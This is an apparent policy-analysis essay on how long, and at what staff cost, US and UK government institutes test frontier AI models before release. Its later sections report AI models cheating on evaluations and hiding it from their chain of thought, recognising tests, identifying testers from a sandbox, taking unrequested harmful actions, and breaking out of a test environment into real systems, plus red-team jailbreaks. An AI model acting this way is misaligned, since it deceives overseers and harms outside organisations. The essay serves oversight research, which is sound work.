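The dispute over the length of the testing window was mostly about whether the government should have one at all. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's political allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, asked him in a letter to have the government vet AI models before release (Axios, *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on the strongest models because foreign adversaries might use them as weapons, according to a Politico report that LaCasse summarised.

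The other side had influence with Trump, who dropped the first draft on 21 May, the day he was due to sign it. He told the press that he disliked "certain aspects" of it and worried that it could weaken America's lead in AI (heise online's *Trump halts key regulation for AI models*). Politico reported that he had just spoken to David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Earlier that month, officials had distanced themselves from a colleague's suggestion of safety reviews for AI like those the FDA does for new drugs (Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026)).

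According to The Next Web, companies objected that compulsory testing would slow American innovation, put American firms behind Chinese ones that face no such requirement, and set a precedent for the government to act as gatekeeper. Even the weaker version, an unpublished framework, drew the gatekeeper objection. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Semafor that it amounted to a "de facto licensing regime".

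None of these objections is about how long a good test takes, and by that measure 30 days is reasonable for the kind of testing the institutes did in 2024. UK AISI's one to two weeks of automated tests would fit into 30 days twice, leaving time for a second round of adjustments like the one o1 needed and for some manual red-teaming. Thirty days is probably also more than testers of o3 got a year or so earlier.

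Ninety days would allow testers to do work that does not fit into 30. UK AISI's cycle of attacks and repairs with OpenAI before GPT-5 took at least two months, and the laboratory biology studies with human participants that US AISI wanted in 2024 would probably also take more than 30 days. The longer period would therefore be useful for testing safeguards and real-world effects, but most of the extra 60 days would add little to measurements of what a model can do on a fixed set of tasks.

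The pace of releases is the best argument against a 90-day testing window. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. With a 90-day window, the government would have had to receive the second model before the first was released. Testers would briefly have been working on both models at once, and users would have been running the older one for most of the time its finished successor was awaiting release.

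How much government testing delays a release depends on what the developer does meanwhile. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it had spent "multiple weeks" attacking and strengthening GPT-5.6 before announcing it. Government testers who work during those weeks don't delay the release. But they get a version the company is still changing, as happened with o1, so their results may not describe the product people end up using.

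OpenAI has argued for avoiding the choice altogether, saying that ongoing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". The work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 supports this, though companies also have an interest in arrangements that never delay a launch. Continuous access would help testers most if it included each new model early. After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give designated government partners "expanded early access" to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with technical staff and computing resources, but it did not commit to a number of days.

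### Two launches the government held up

Within weeks of the order, the American government had intervened in two releases. Testing accounts for only part of the delay from such interventions, though people sometimes describe all of it as testing time.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after 19 days without it. Moon (2026) also reported its return in *US government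 allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

The finding that led the government to impose the controls came from researchers at Amazon, not from government testers. They had discovered a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models, found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and concluded that the bypass was minor. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI was not publishing its assessments at the time, so this is only Anthropic's account.

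Some of the 19 days clearly went to technical work, but the exact share is unknown because Anthropic did not say when it finished the classifier or how long CAISI took to test it. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned five days before Fable 5. Anthropic built the new classifier for Fable 5, so testing it is very unlikely to have delayed Mythos 5. The two weeks before Mythos 5 returned look more like time spent deciding who should be allowed to use it.

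Transformer's reporting fits this reading. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But it was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Another White House official pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

None of the 19 days counts as part of an access window in the sense used here, because the public already had the model. CAISI apparently ran its own test only days before the model went offline. Since the model was on sale for just three days, that test could have come shortly before the launch or after it.

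The testing of GPT-5.6 was closer to a real pre-release test. OpenAI announced the model in June and, at the government's request, gave it first to a small group of partners. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) puts their number at about 20 and describes "weeks of government testing". The Commerce Department then approved a wide release, which Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6* expected on Thursday 9 July.

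The announcement came after the executive order of 2 June and before the end of the month, so the preview lasted between 9 and 37 days, though "weeks" would rule out the shortest part of that range. During the preview, CAISI ran additional tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to an Axios story that Reuters relayed in Business Standard's *OpenAI gets US govt's approval for broad rollout of advanced GPT-5.6 model*. The government was also deciding who could use the model. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to IBTimes UK's *GPT-5.6 Rollout Delayed*.

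Testing and approvals overlapped during the preview, so the length of testing can't be found by counting the whole preview or by subtracting the approvals. CAISI had up to about five weeks between the announcement and the public release, possibly with some access before that. According to Transformer, CAISI was only "peripherally involved" in the decisions to delay and approve the model. Its testing may have set the earliest possible approval date, with other officials choosing the actual date.

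The delays of 2026 are therefore poor evidence of how fast the government could test models. Waiting for a meeting can delay an approval as easily as waiting for test results, and hiring more testers would not make the meetings happen sooner.

### Testing in turn

In 2024 the two institutes tested the same models in parallel and shared their findings. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald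 Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

When governments test a model one after another, the developer has to choose between a later release and a shorter test. For example, if the American testers use the full 30 days and UK AISI then needs 14, testing would end 14 days after a release planned for day 30.

| Arrangement | Days for the US testers | Days for UK AISI | Release |
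|---|---|---|---|
| Both start on day 0 | 30 | 30 | Day 30 |
| US first, release date fixed | 30 | 0 | Day 30 |
| US first, release waits for the UK | 30 | 14 | Day 44 |
| US first, but with a shorter test | 16 | 14 | Day 30 |

In the parallel case, UK AISI gets more time than it needs and nobody waits. In every other row, somebody loses at least two weeks. A developer with competitors is most likely to choose the second row, since both tests are voluntary and the US government has more ways to act against a developer that displeases it.

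The second tester gets a version closer to the final product, which matters most for testing safeguards, and could build on the first tester's results if the two share them. These advantages are small if the second tester has no time left.

The June order may already have pointed in this direction. It put government access ahead of release to "other trusted partners", so if UK AISI is one of those partners, American agencies are meant to go first. The official quoted by Politico said that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

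Henry de Zoete, by then the director of UK AISI, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute also worked on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's model card listed several vulnerabilities it had found, according to Transformer. The American testers may have finished with those models first, or OpenAI may not have waited for them. Anthropic, however, made Mythos 5.1 available only to American organisations, and de Zoete wrote that nobody outside the United States had access (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

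On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to evaluate the most powerful models before release after all (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). He said its scientists were already testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how durable the arrangement was, he said a country that depends on foreign technology must be realistic about how long any deal will last (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The announcement does not by itself bring back the parallel testing of 2024, because the institute could still have to wait until another institute has tested a model, even if both test it before release.

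## How many people one assessment takes

US AISI and UK AISI did not include the number of testers in their joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Without that number, three weeks of access could mean three person-weeks of testing or three hundred. Estimating the staff time spent on one model therefore requires working down from a larger total, such as an institute's whole staff or annual budget.

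### What a visitor saw

In spring 2026 a New York Times reporter watched four experts at UK AISI try to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct requests but eventually gave them a recipe after they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. According to the story, republished in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, the same red team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips.

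If four people spent those six hours on the attack, it took 24 hours of labour, or 0.6 person-weeks. But somebody had to write the attack software beforehand, and staff had to report the weakness to OpenAI and may have had to test the repair. Hacking safeguards are also only one of the things the institute tests, so the six hours may be a very small part of the whole assessment.

Most official descriptions of the testing teams don't give headcounts. A UK government press release from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls the British testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world but doesn't give its size. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute tracked its growth by adding up the years its staff had spent working on frontier AI. The total rose from 150 to 168 between November and January, an increase that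 could come from one hire with 18 years' experience or nine with two years each.

### How many people work at the institutes

When Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, joined the government in June 2023, his department had one AI researcher. Almost a year later, the AI Security Institute (2024) reported that it had hired more than 30 technical researchers. Its website now lists "100+ technical staff", on a page that dates from December 2025 or later. The New York Times put the whole institute at roughly 100 employees in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the website's figure because the institute also employs policy, operations and strategy staff. The reporter may have rounded down or counted only the technical staff.

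The best figure for American staff comes from a February 2025 press story about the departure of Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US AISI. *U.S. AI Safety Institute director leaves role* (2025), a copy of the story on Awesome Capital's blog, says the institute employed "more than two dozen staffers" in Washington and San Francisco. A blog is a weak source, but later reporting supports the number. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times the American centre's staff, so if the British total was about 100, the American one was at most about 33.

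Thirty is therefore a reasonable estimate of the American centre's staff, though the number may have fallen since. AP reported in November 2026 that people had left. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, none of the centre's six teams was hiring as of 30 September. Reuters reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, and moving them would remove a tenth of a staff of 30.

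Both institutes have trouble competing for staff. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and some of its employees turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. In an earlier job notice, NIST used a special direct-hire authority because of a "severe shortage of candidates". The American centre hires only US citizens. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that expert evaluators could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted to bring them in for temporary "tours of duty" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

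### Dividing the staff by the models

The simplest way to estimate staff time per assessment is to divide the total weeks an institute's staff worked over a period by the number of models it tested in that period. The figures below are based on 46 working weeks a year.

For UK AISI, the period runs from its founding in November 2023 to December 2025, or 25 months. Assuming steady hiring between the few known staff counts, the institute had about 14 technical staff in November 2023, 30 in May 2024 and 100 in December 2025. That gives an average of 22 for the first six months and 65 for the other nineteen, or 55 overall. Starting the whole period at 30 instead of 14 would raise the average to 65.

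The number of models is less certain. By October 2024 the AI Security Institute had reported results for four models and carried out "several" pre-deployment tests. The December 2025 press release mentions two years of testing but gives no total. The table uses an assumed total of 30 models, a little more than one a month.

The period for the American centre runs from August 2024, when the centre made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, to May 2026, when NIST announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

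| | UK AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 months | 20 months |
| Average staff | 55 (technical only) | 30 (everyone) |
| Person-weeks worked | About 5,270 | About 2,300 |
| Models or evaluations | 30 (assumed) | 40 |
| Person-weeks for each | About 175 | About 58 |

UK AISI's figure rises to about 260 person-weeks per model if it tested only 20 models and falls to about 130 if it tested 40. The American figure ranges from 48 person-weeks with 25 staff to 77 with 40.

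The American and British counts measure different things, so the Americans probably didn't work three times as fast. Pre-release tests are probably only part of NIST's total, and it is unclear what NIST counts as one evaluation. For example, the centre's 2025 study of DeepSeek compared seven models, and NIST could have counted it as one evaluation or several. If half of the 40 evaluations were quick checks that took almost no time, the other half could have taken up to 115 person-weeks each.

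Similarly, a model might be on the British list because UK AISI ran every test it had, or because one team spent a few days attacking its safeguards. Models that both institutes tested, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, belong in both counts, and the total government effort on each is the two institutes' work combined.

### Why these figures are ceilings

The calculation above counts all staff time as model testing, including time spent on other work. UK AISI also researches alignment (whether AI systems reliably behave as intended), methods for controlling systems that don't, and ways to make society more resilient as AI spreads. It published a study showing that chatbots can change people's political opinions. Its staff maintain Inspect, and the institute is distributing more than £15 million in research grants, which takes staff time to administer.

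The American centre is smaller, but President Trump's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks, including writing voluntary standards, coordinating federal agencies and analysing global competition in AI. Four of its six teams (agent security, chemistry and biology, cyber, and frontier assessment) do work that clearly resembles the 2024 model tests. The Applied Systems team studies how people use AI in real settings, and the Partnerships team writes guidelines and manages agreements.

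If the six teams are about equal in size, around 20 of the 30 people work on teams that test models, which lowers the American figure from 58 person-weeks per evaluation to about 38. Those people also have other duties. The job notice for the frontier assessment team lists developing new evaluation methods, following strategic competition, tracking the spread of AI, writing briefings and building infrastructure. If they spend half their time running tests, the figure falls to about 19 person-weeks.

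The length of the access window gives a separate upper limit on staff time that doesn't depend on how evaluations are counted. None of the outside testers of OpenAI's o3 had the model for more than about three weeks. If all 30 people at the American centre had worked only on o3 for three weeks, they would have done 90 person-weeks of work. UK AISI, with perhaps 70 technical staff by then, could have done 210. Both institutes probably did far less, because their staff had other models and projects to work on. These limits exclude work on the tests before the window and analysis after the release.

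### What the money would buy

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, published a budget for the American centre in 2026 that separates the cost of running tests from the cost of building them. It estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan asks of it, while a minimal version that could run only basic evaluations would need $26 million.

Salaries make up most of both budgets. The Institute for Progress starts with a salary of $195,200, near the top of the federal scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and the cost of running the organisation. That comes to about $350,000 per person per year, or about $7,600 per person-week. It divides the work of the full centre into four parts:

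| Work | Cost per year | People at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6m | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7m | 39 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2m | 29 |
| Bringing experts into government | $3.5m | 10 |

The other $32 million pays for leadership and support staff, overheads, contractors and computing. The Institute for Progress uses a ratio of one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, which it says is in line with UK AISI and METR.

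Its team for monitoring and running tests would have 39 people, more than the American centre appears to employ in total. They would work about 1,800 person-weeks a year. The centre completed 40 evaluations in 20 months, or 24 a year. At that rate, the larger team could spend 75 person-weeks on each evaluation if it did nothing else. But the same $13.7 million also pays for studying foreign AI projects and helping to analyse reports of AI-enabled attacks, which would take some of the team's time.

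Running tests takes 26% of the $52 million budgeted for the four kinds of work, and developing tests and standards takes 47%. If the existing institutes divide their time in the same way, the British ceiling of 175 person-weeks includes about 46 for running the tests on a model, and the American ceiling of 58 includes about 15. This is a big assumption, since the budget comes from the Institute for Progress's description of a centre that doesn't exist. But 15 is close to the 19 that came from counting the American teams, and both are well below the American ceiling.

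How much development work to count toward each model depends on how long a test remains useful. The Institute for Progress expects evaluation suites to last many years before they need major updates, so engineers can build them and then move to other work. If that is right, most of the 70 people's work is done early and serves many later models. This expectation seems optimistic for tests of hacking skills, which stop being informative once most models can pass them, but probably less so for the software that runs the tests. A reasonable middle course is to divide two years of development work among the models tested in those years. On that basis, developing and running tests takes about 40 person-weeks per evaluation in the United States and about 130 in Britain.

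The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a centre called CAISI+, which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. It would have 80–150 technical staff, so the running cost would be about $840,000 to $1 million a year for each of them, more than twice the Institute for Progress figure. Much of the difference probably comes from the proposed computing facility. The centre would run some models on its own machines, where testers could examine the models' internal workings, and it would have to protect those machines against theft by foreign governments.

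If CAISI+ ran 24 evaluations a year, its staff could spend at most 150 to 290 person-weeks on each, compared with at most 58 at the existing centre. But the memo sets no target for how many models it would evaluate, and the staff would also do safety research and prepare emergency assessments for the president.

Actual American funding is far below either proposal. The table shows how many staff each budget would fund at the Institute for Progress' rates, after subtracting the institute's allowances for other overheads (10% of salaries) and for contractors and computing (18% of salaries plus those overheads).

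| Budget | Per year | People it would pay for | Staff reported or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre, basic funding, 2024–2026 | $10m | 22 | More than two dozen in February 2025 |
| US centre, 2026, including a loan | $15m | 33 | About 30 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (proposed) | $20m | 44 | Not stated |
| Institute for Progress, minimal centre | $26m | 57 | Not stated |
| White House request for 2027 | $27m | 59 | Not stated |
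| Federation of American Scientists' CAISI+ | $67–155m | 147–341 | 80–150 technical |
| Institute for Progress, full centre | $84m | 185 | Not stated |
| UK AISI | £66m (about $88m) | 194 | More than 100 technical |

The first two rows are the most useful for checking the headcount. Congress gave the centre $10 million in each year from 2024 to 2026, and a federal technology fund lent it another $10 million, spread over 2025 and 2026. That would pay for 22 to 33 people, which matches the press reports. So the American figure of 58 person-weeks is probably about right as a ceiling, provided that the count of 40 evaluations means what it appears to mean.

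The $27 million request consists of an $11 million base and $16 million for expansion, including rapid tests of frontier systems and evaluations of Chinese models. According to the Institute for Progress, officials prepared it before the releases of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act, expects the centre to need closer to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it. Transformer reported that House rules kept the bill from exceeding $20 million.

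At American rates, the British budget would pay for 194 people, but the institute reports a little over 100 technical staff. Pay does not explain the difference, because the institute's £145,000 is almost exactly the salary that the Institute for Progress assumed. At that salary and with the same 1.8 multiplier, 100 people cost £26 million, which leaves £40 million for other staff, grants, contractors and computing. Comparing budgets therefore exaggerates how many more people the British institute can put on a model.

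The loan also explains why published comparisons of the two institutes disagree. AP put American funding at about one-eighth of the British level by comparing the centre's $10 million with Britain's £66 million. Transformer used the same British figure but included half of the loan in American funding, and put British funding at almost six times the American level.

### Work that doesn't appear in the staff totals

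Both ceilings leave out people who help assess a model but don't work for the institute. In the United States, nobody has published the hours that experts from other agencies contribute. If ten agencies each lent one person for a week, they would add ten person-weeks to a test, on top of the 15 estimated for the centre's own staff.

The centre also brings in guest researchers and works with non-profit organisations, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Its accounts can leave out almost all of the cost of borrowed staff. For example, the Institute for Progress suggested expanding the centre temporarily with staff on loan from partner agencies that would keep paying their salaries.

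Contractors mostly help build the tests. In October 2025 the centre chose the consulting firm Signature Science to help develop benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, under an agreement worth up to $3 million. Signature Science (2025) described its staff as threat experts who can play malicious users. The firm also offers studies in which novices try to do expert laboratory work with a model's help. At $350,000 per person per year, $3 million would buy about 390 person-weeks, a sixth of the time the centre's own staff worked in 20 months. The actual labour could be much less, because the centre may not spend the full sum and consultants often charge more than a federal employee costs.

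The staff totals also exclude Scale AI's work on DualChem, which FedScoop described, and the tasks that METR wrote for UK AISI. This work is still part of the assessments, even though outside organisations do it.

### The range

Another estimate starts with a single test instead of an annual total. The 2024 tests covered four areas, counting the safeguard tests on Claude. If each area had a team of four, like the one the New York Times watched, and each team worked for two or three weeks, the assessment would take 32 to 48 person-weeks. This is little more than an informed guess, because the team size comes from one team on one day.

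The figure of 40 person-weeks per evaluation is close to the British estimate of 46 for running the tests on one model. But the American centre can't have spent that much on every evaluation. Forty evaluations at 40 person-weeks each would have taken 1,600 of the 2,300 person-weeks its staff worked, leaving less than a third for building tests and its other duties. Many of the 40 evaluations were probably smaller.

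An institute needs roughly 15 to 75 person-weeks to run one assessment, and about 40 is the best single estimate for a test as broad as those of 2024. At the Institute for Progress' rate, 40 person-weeks would cost about $300,000. The range rises to about 40 to 130 person-weeks if it includes each model's share of the time spent developing the tests. The two institutes tested o1 jointly, so that assessment probably took more staff time in total than either institute spent.

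The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the British estimate of 46 person-weeks for running the tests.

| Assumption | Figure used | Alternatives | Person-weeks per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff time spent running tests | 26% | 13% or 50% | 23 or 88 |
| Number of models tested | 30 | 20 or 40 | 69 or 35 |
| Average technical staff | 55 | 50 or 65 | 42 or 55 |

The estimate depends most on the share of staff time spent on testing. That figure also has the weakest evidence, because it comes from a think tank's plan for another institute. A list of the models UK AISI has tested, with the tests it ran on each, would improve the estimate much more than an exact headcount.

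The biggest uncertainty for the American centre is what NIST means by an evaluation. If the same 26% share applies, its staff spent about 600 person-weeks running tests over the 20 months. That averages 15 person-weeks for each of 40 evaluations, but if only ten were full assessments and the others took almost no time, those ten could have taken 60 each.

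## How the work per model has changed since 2024

The estimate of about 40 person-weeks is for a test as broad as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Testing a 2026 model involves longer tasks, stronger safeguards and more subjects, but testers also have better software. There are no published staff hours, so each step of the work has to be compared separately.

Most of the British measurements come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which UK AISI published in December 2025. The institute wrote that it had researched more than 30 frontier systems in two years, which fits the 30 models assumed in the person-week estimate.

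### Stronger safeguards

UK AISI tried to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. For the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public, and the model then complied with 98% of the harmful requests. For the later model, UK AISI needed more than seven hours of expert time and had to develop a new attack, which worked on 89% of requests.

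That is a 40-fold increase, but seven hours is still only one working day. Repetition adds more to the workload, because a company may defend against one kind of request well and another badly, and every repair needs a new test. For example, UK AISI took six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The jailbreak, probably the one that the New York Times described, worked on every harmful hacking request the institute tried, according to the AI news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

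The lower six-hour figure doesn't mean that safeguards got weaker, because the seven-hour figure is for biology, which companies defend most heavily. UK AISI wrote in 2025 that jailbreaks for other subjects were often much easier to find.

Later safeguards may take longer to break. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates don't show how long an outside expert would need to break the safeguards. Testers who find no jailbreak also have to decide when to stop looking, and a government team with a few weeks of access would have to stop well before the 1,000 hours that Anthropic's bug bounty reached.

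### Longer tasks

The Cybench attempts in 2024 may have lasted no more than about 50 minutes each. UK AISI now also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to complete a long sequence of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

Each model gets ten attempts at a 32-step cyberattack. Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps three times and GPT-5.5 twice. Two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%, so this test can't show which model is better. Testers would need about 60 attempts to narrow the range to ten percentage points on either side of the estimate.

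Some runs now last longer than a day. After its models reached real computer systems during tests, Anthropic examined seven of the runs and found that each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. These runs were probably longer than usual, because several of the models had trouble reaching their intended targets. Testers who run ten such attempts at the same time may still wait 34 hours for the last one. If they then have to start again because of a fault, as they did with o1, they lose another day and a half.

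Computing costs have also grown. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some frontier evaluations now require hundreds of millions of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. Testers could save money by setting a lower token limit, but the institute had already found that fixed limits make newer models in particular look less capable than they are.

Elicitation can also take weeks. For the *Trends Report*, UK AISI spent two weeks improving the agent software around one leading model, using a separate set of practice tasks. Two weeks is the upper end of its 2024 estimate for a whole automated test.

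The two weeks of work also raised the model's success rate on the practice tasks by nearly ten percentage points and saved computing time. UK AISI reported that the improved agent needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. If the improvements work for the next model too, staff won't have to repeat all of this work. But o1's trouble with tool calls showed that a new model can need its own changes.

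### More subjects

Since the joint tests of 2024, UK AISI has added tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers and whether they can deliberately underperform when asked. In 2026, according to its blog summaries, it also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research and whether companies' internal monitoring systems could withstand attack. In September it reported a new simulation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out harmful actions nobody had asked for more often than earlier OpenAI models.

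People can't watch every step an AI agent takes, so companies use software to monitor what agents do. Some of this software reads the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning that the model writes down while working. Testers therefore want to know whether that reasoning would reveal bad behaviour. They have to compare what a model wrote with what it did, which takes more judgement than checking whether it found the flag in a hacking test.

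Biology tests have also moved beyond written questions. UK AISI had people without a scientific background write laboratory instructions, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times higher for people with a model. The institute also checked some AI-written instructions in a laboratory. Such studies require participants, laboratory time and scientists, so testers are unlikely to repeat them for every new model.

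Some tests must now happen before a company's own staff can use a model widely. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of this kind with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before it uses Astra internally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* noted that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only after the review, while employees were using the model under monitoring. It concluded that testing before deployment is still necessary but that monitoring in use should become the main means of control.

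### What automation saves

UK AISI released Inspect in April 2024. Tests take less time to set up and run with it because staff don't have to write new code for each model. In November 2024 the institute added dozens of ready-made evaluations. It has not published a comparison with how long tests took before Inspect, so the time saving is plausible but unmeasured.

The evidence is better for stopping tests early. Testers normally give a model each task a fixed number of times, often ten, even if it gets the task right every time. AISI's *Early Stopping* describes a feature of Inspect that skips the remaining attempts once the results are consistent. A newer tool, optstop, calculates how uncertain the score is and stops the test when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing.

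*Knowing When to Stop*, the paper on optstop, reports that early stopping cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% in an evaluation with 200 questions and ten attempts at each, from 2,000 to between 60 and 860. The overall conclusions stayed the same. UK AISI ran these trials on public benchmarks such as maths questions. A 32-step attack simulation with two successes in ten attempts would probably still need all ten, because the result is uncertain. Early stopping mostly saves machine time, although staff also have fewer transcripts to read.

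Reusing tasks saves staff time. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that building its evaluation suites had taken "thousands of hours". At the minimum of 2,000 hours, or 50 person-weeks, each model's share would be less than two person-weeks if the institute used the tasks on 30 models. Building new suites for each model would take 50 person-weeks every time. Reuse helps only while the tasks remain difficult enough to be useful.

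Automated grading reduces the time staff spend scoring answers. UK AISI has two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in chemistry and one in biology. Ten attempts at each question produce at least 5,600 answers per model. If a scientist needed two minutes to grade each answer, grading them all would take 187 hours, or almost five person-weeks. Language models grade the answers instead, though UK AISI wrote that validating them remains "a significant focus".

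AI systems also help staff read transcripts, the records of everything a model did during a test. UK AISI has released two tools for this, Inspect Scout and Transect. CAISI built a tool to search its past evaluations for cheating.

Anthropic's search for security incidents in July 2026 shows both the speed and limits of such tools. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, in a review that covered 141,006 runs. In August, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts with simple filters and had Claude review the 9.2 million they flagged. People would have needed about 1.5 million hours to read those at ten minutes each.

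There is less evidence that AI agents save time by building tests. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its research platform, which is closer to checking a test environment than to writing new tasks.

### What people still have to check

A published score is valid only if the model solved the task in the intended way. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside a task's scope or that the rules forbid. All five models AISI tested tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

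UK AISI used a language model to find these attempts, but staff had to revise this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and it may still miss some cases. Asking the tested models was also unreliable because they did not consistently admit what they had done, and they often left it out of their chain of thought. UK AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes.

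Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model in the cheating study. At ten minutes per run, as in the estimate for o1's Cybench transcripts, reading them all would take 79 hours, or two person-weeks per model. Reading only the 14.1% in which GPT-5.4 was caught cheating would take 11 hours, but would leave out the attempts that the monitor missed. Transcripts of day-long runs would also take more than ten minutes each to read.

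Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and their behaviour may then be a poor guide to what they do elsewhere. Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. Testers can make tests more realistic, but removing every clue is hard. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its isolated test environments had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, even though the institute had taken some precautions.

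Faulty tasks also need a person's attention. A configuration error made one task in UK AISI's hacking tests impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way around the problem until it set off a security alert at the institute. If staff had looked only at the score, they might have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

Models have also outgrown some tests. Every frontier model that UK AISI tests now beats human experts on the institute's questions about fixing laboratory experiments. In 2025 UK AISI tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level hacking tasks, and in April 2026 GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of tasks at that level. No model had yet solved UK AISI's seven-step simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. If a hacking suite goes from nearly impossible to mostly solved in about a year, its developers can't spread the cost of building it over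 many years of models, which the Institute for Progress had expected them to do.

### The cost of security

Testers often work with a model's safeguards switched off, so a mistake in the test environment can have consequences outside it. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began its own review and stopped all its cyber evaluations.

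The first three incidents found happened in the test environment of an outside partner, Irregular. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic had told the Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected, and the models gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

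Anthropic resumed its internal evaluations after a brief pause, but external cyber evaluations of unreleased models stayed on hold for "several weeks", Reuters reported. Anthropic announced on 31 August that the external evaluations had resumed. If their pause began on 23 July, it lasted at most 39 days and may have exceeded the 30 days that the June executive order allows for government testing. Mythos 5.1 came out the day after the announcement, so outside testers could have tested its hacking skills only before the pause or between the end of the pause and the release.

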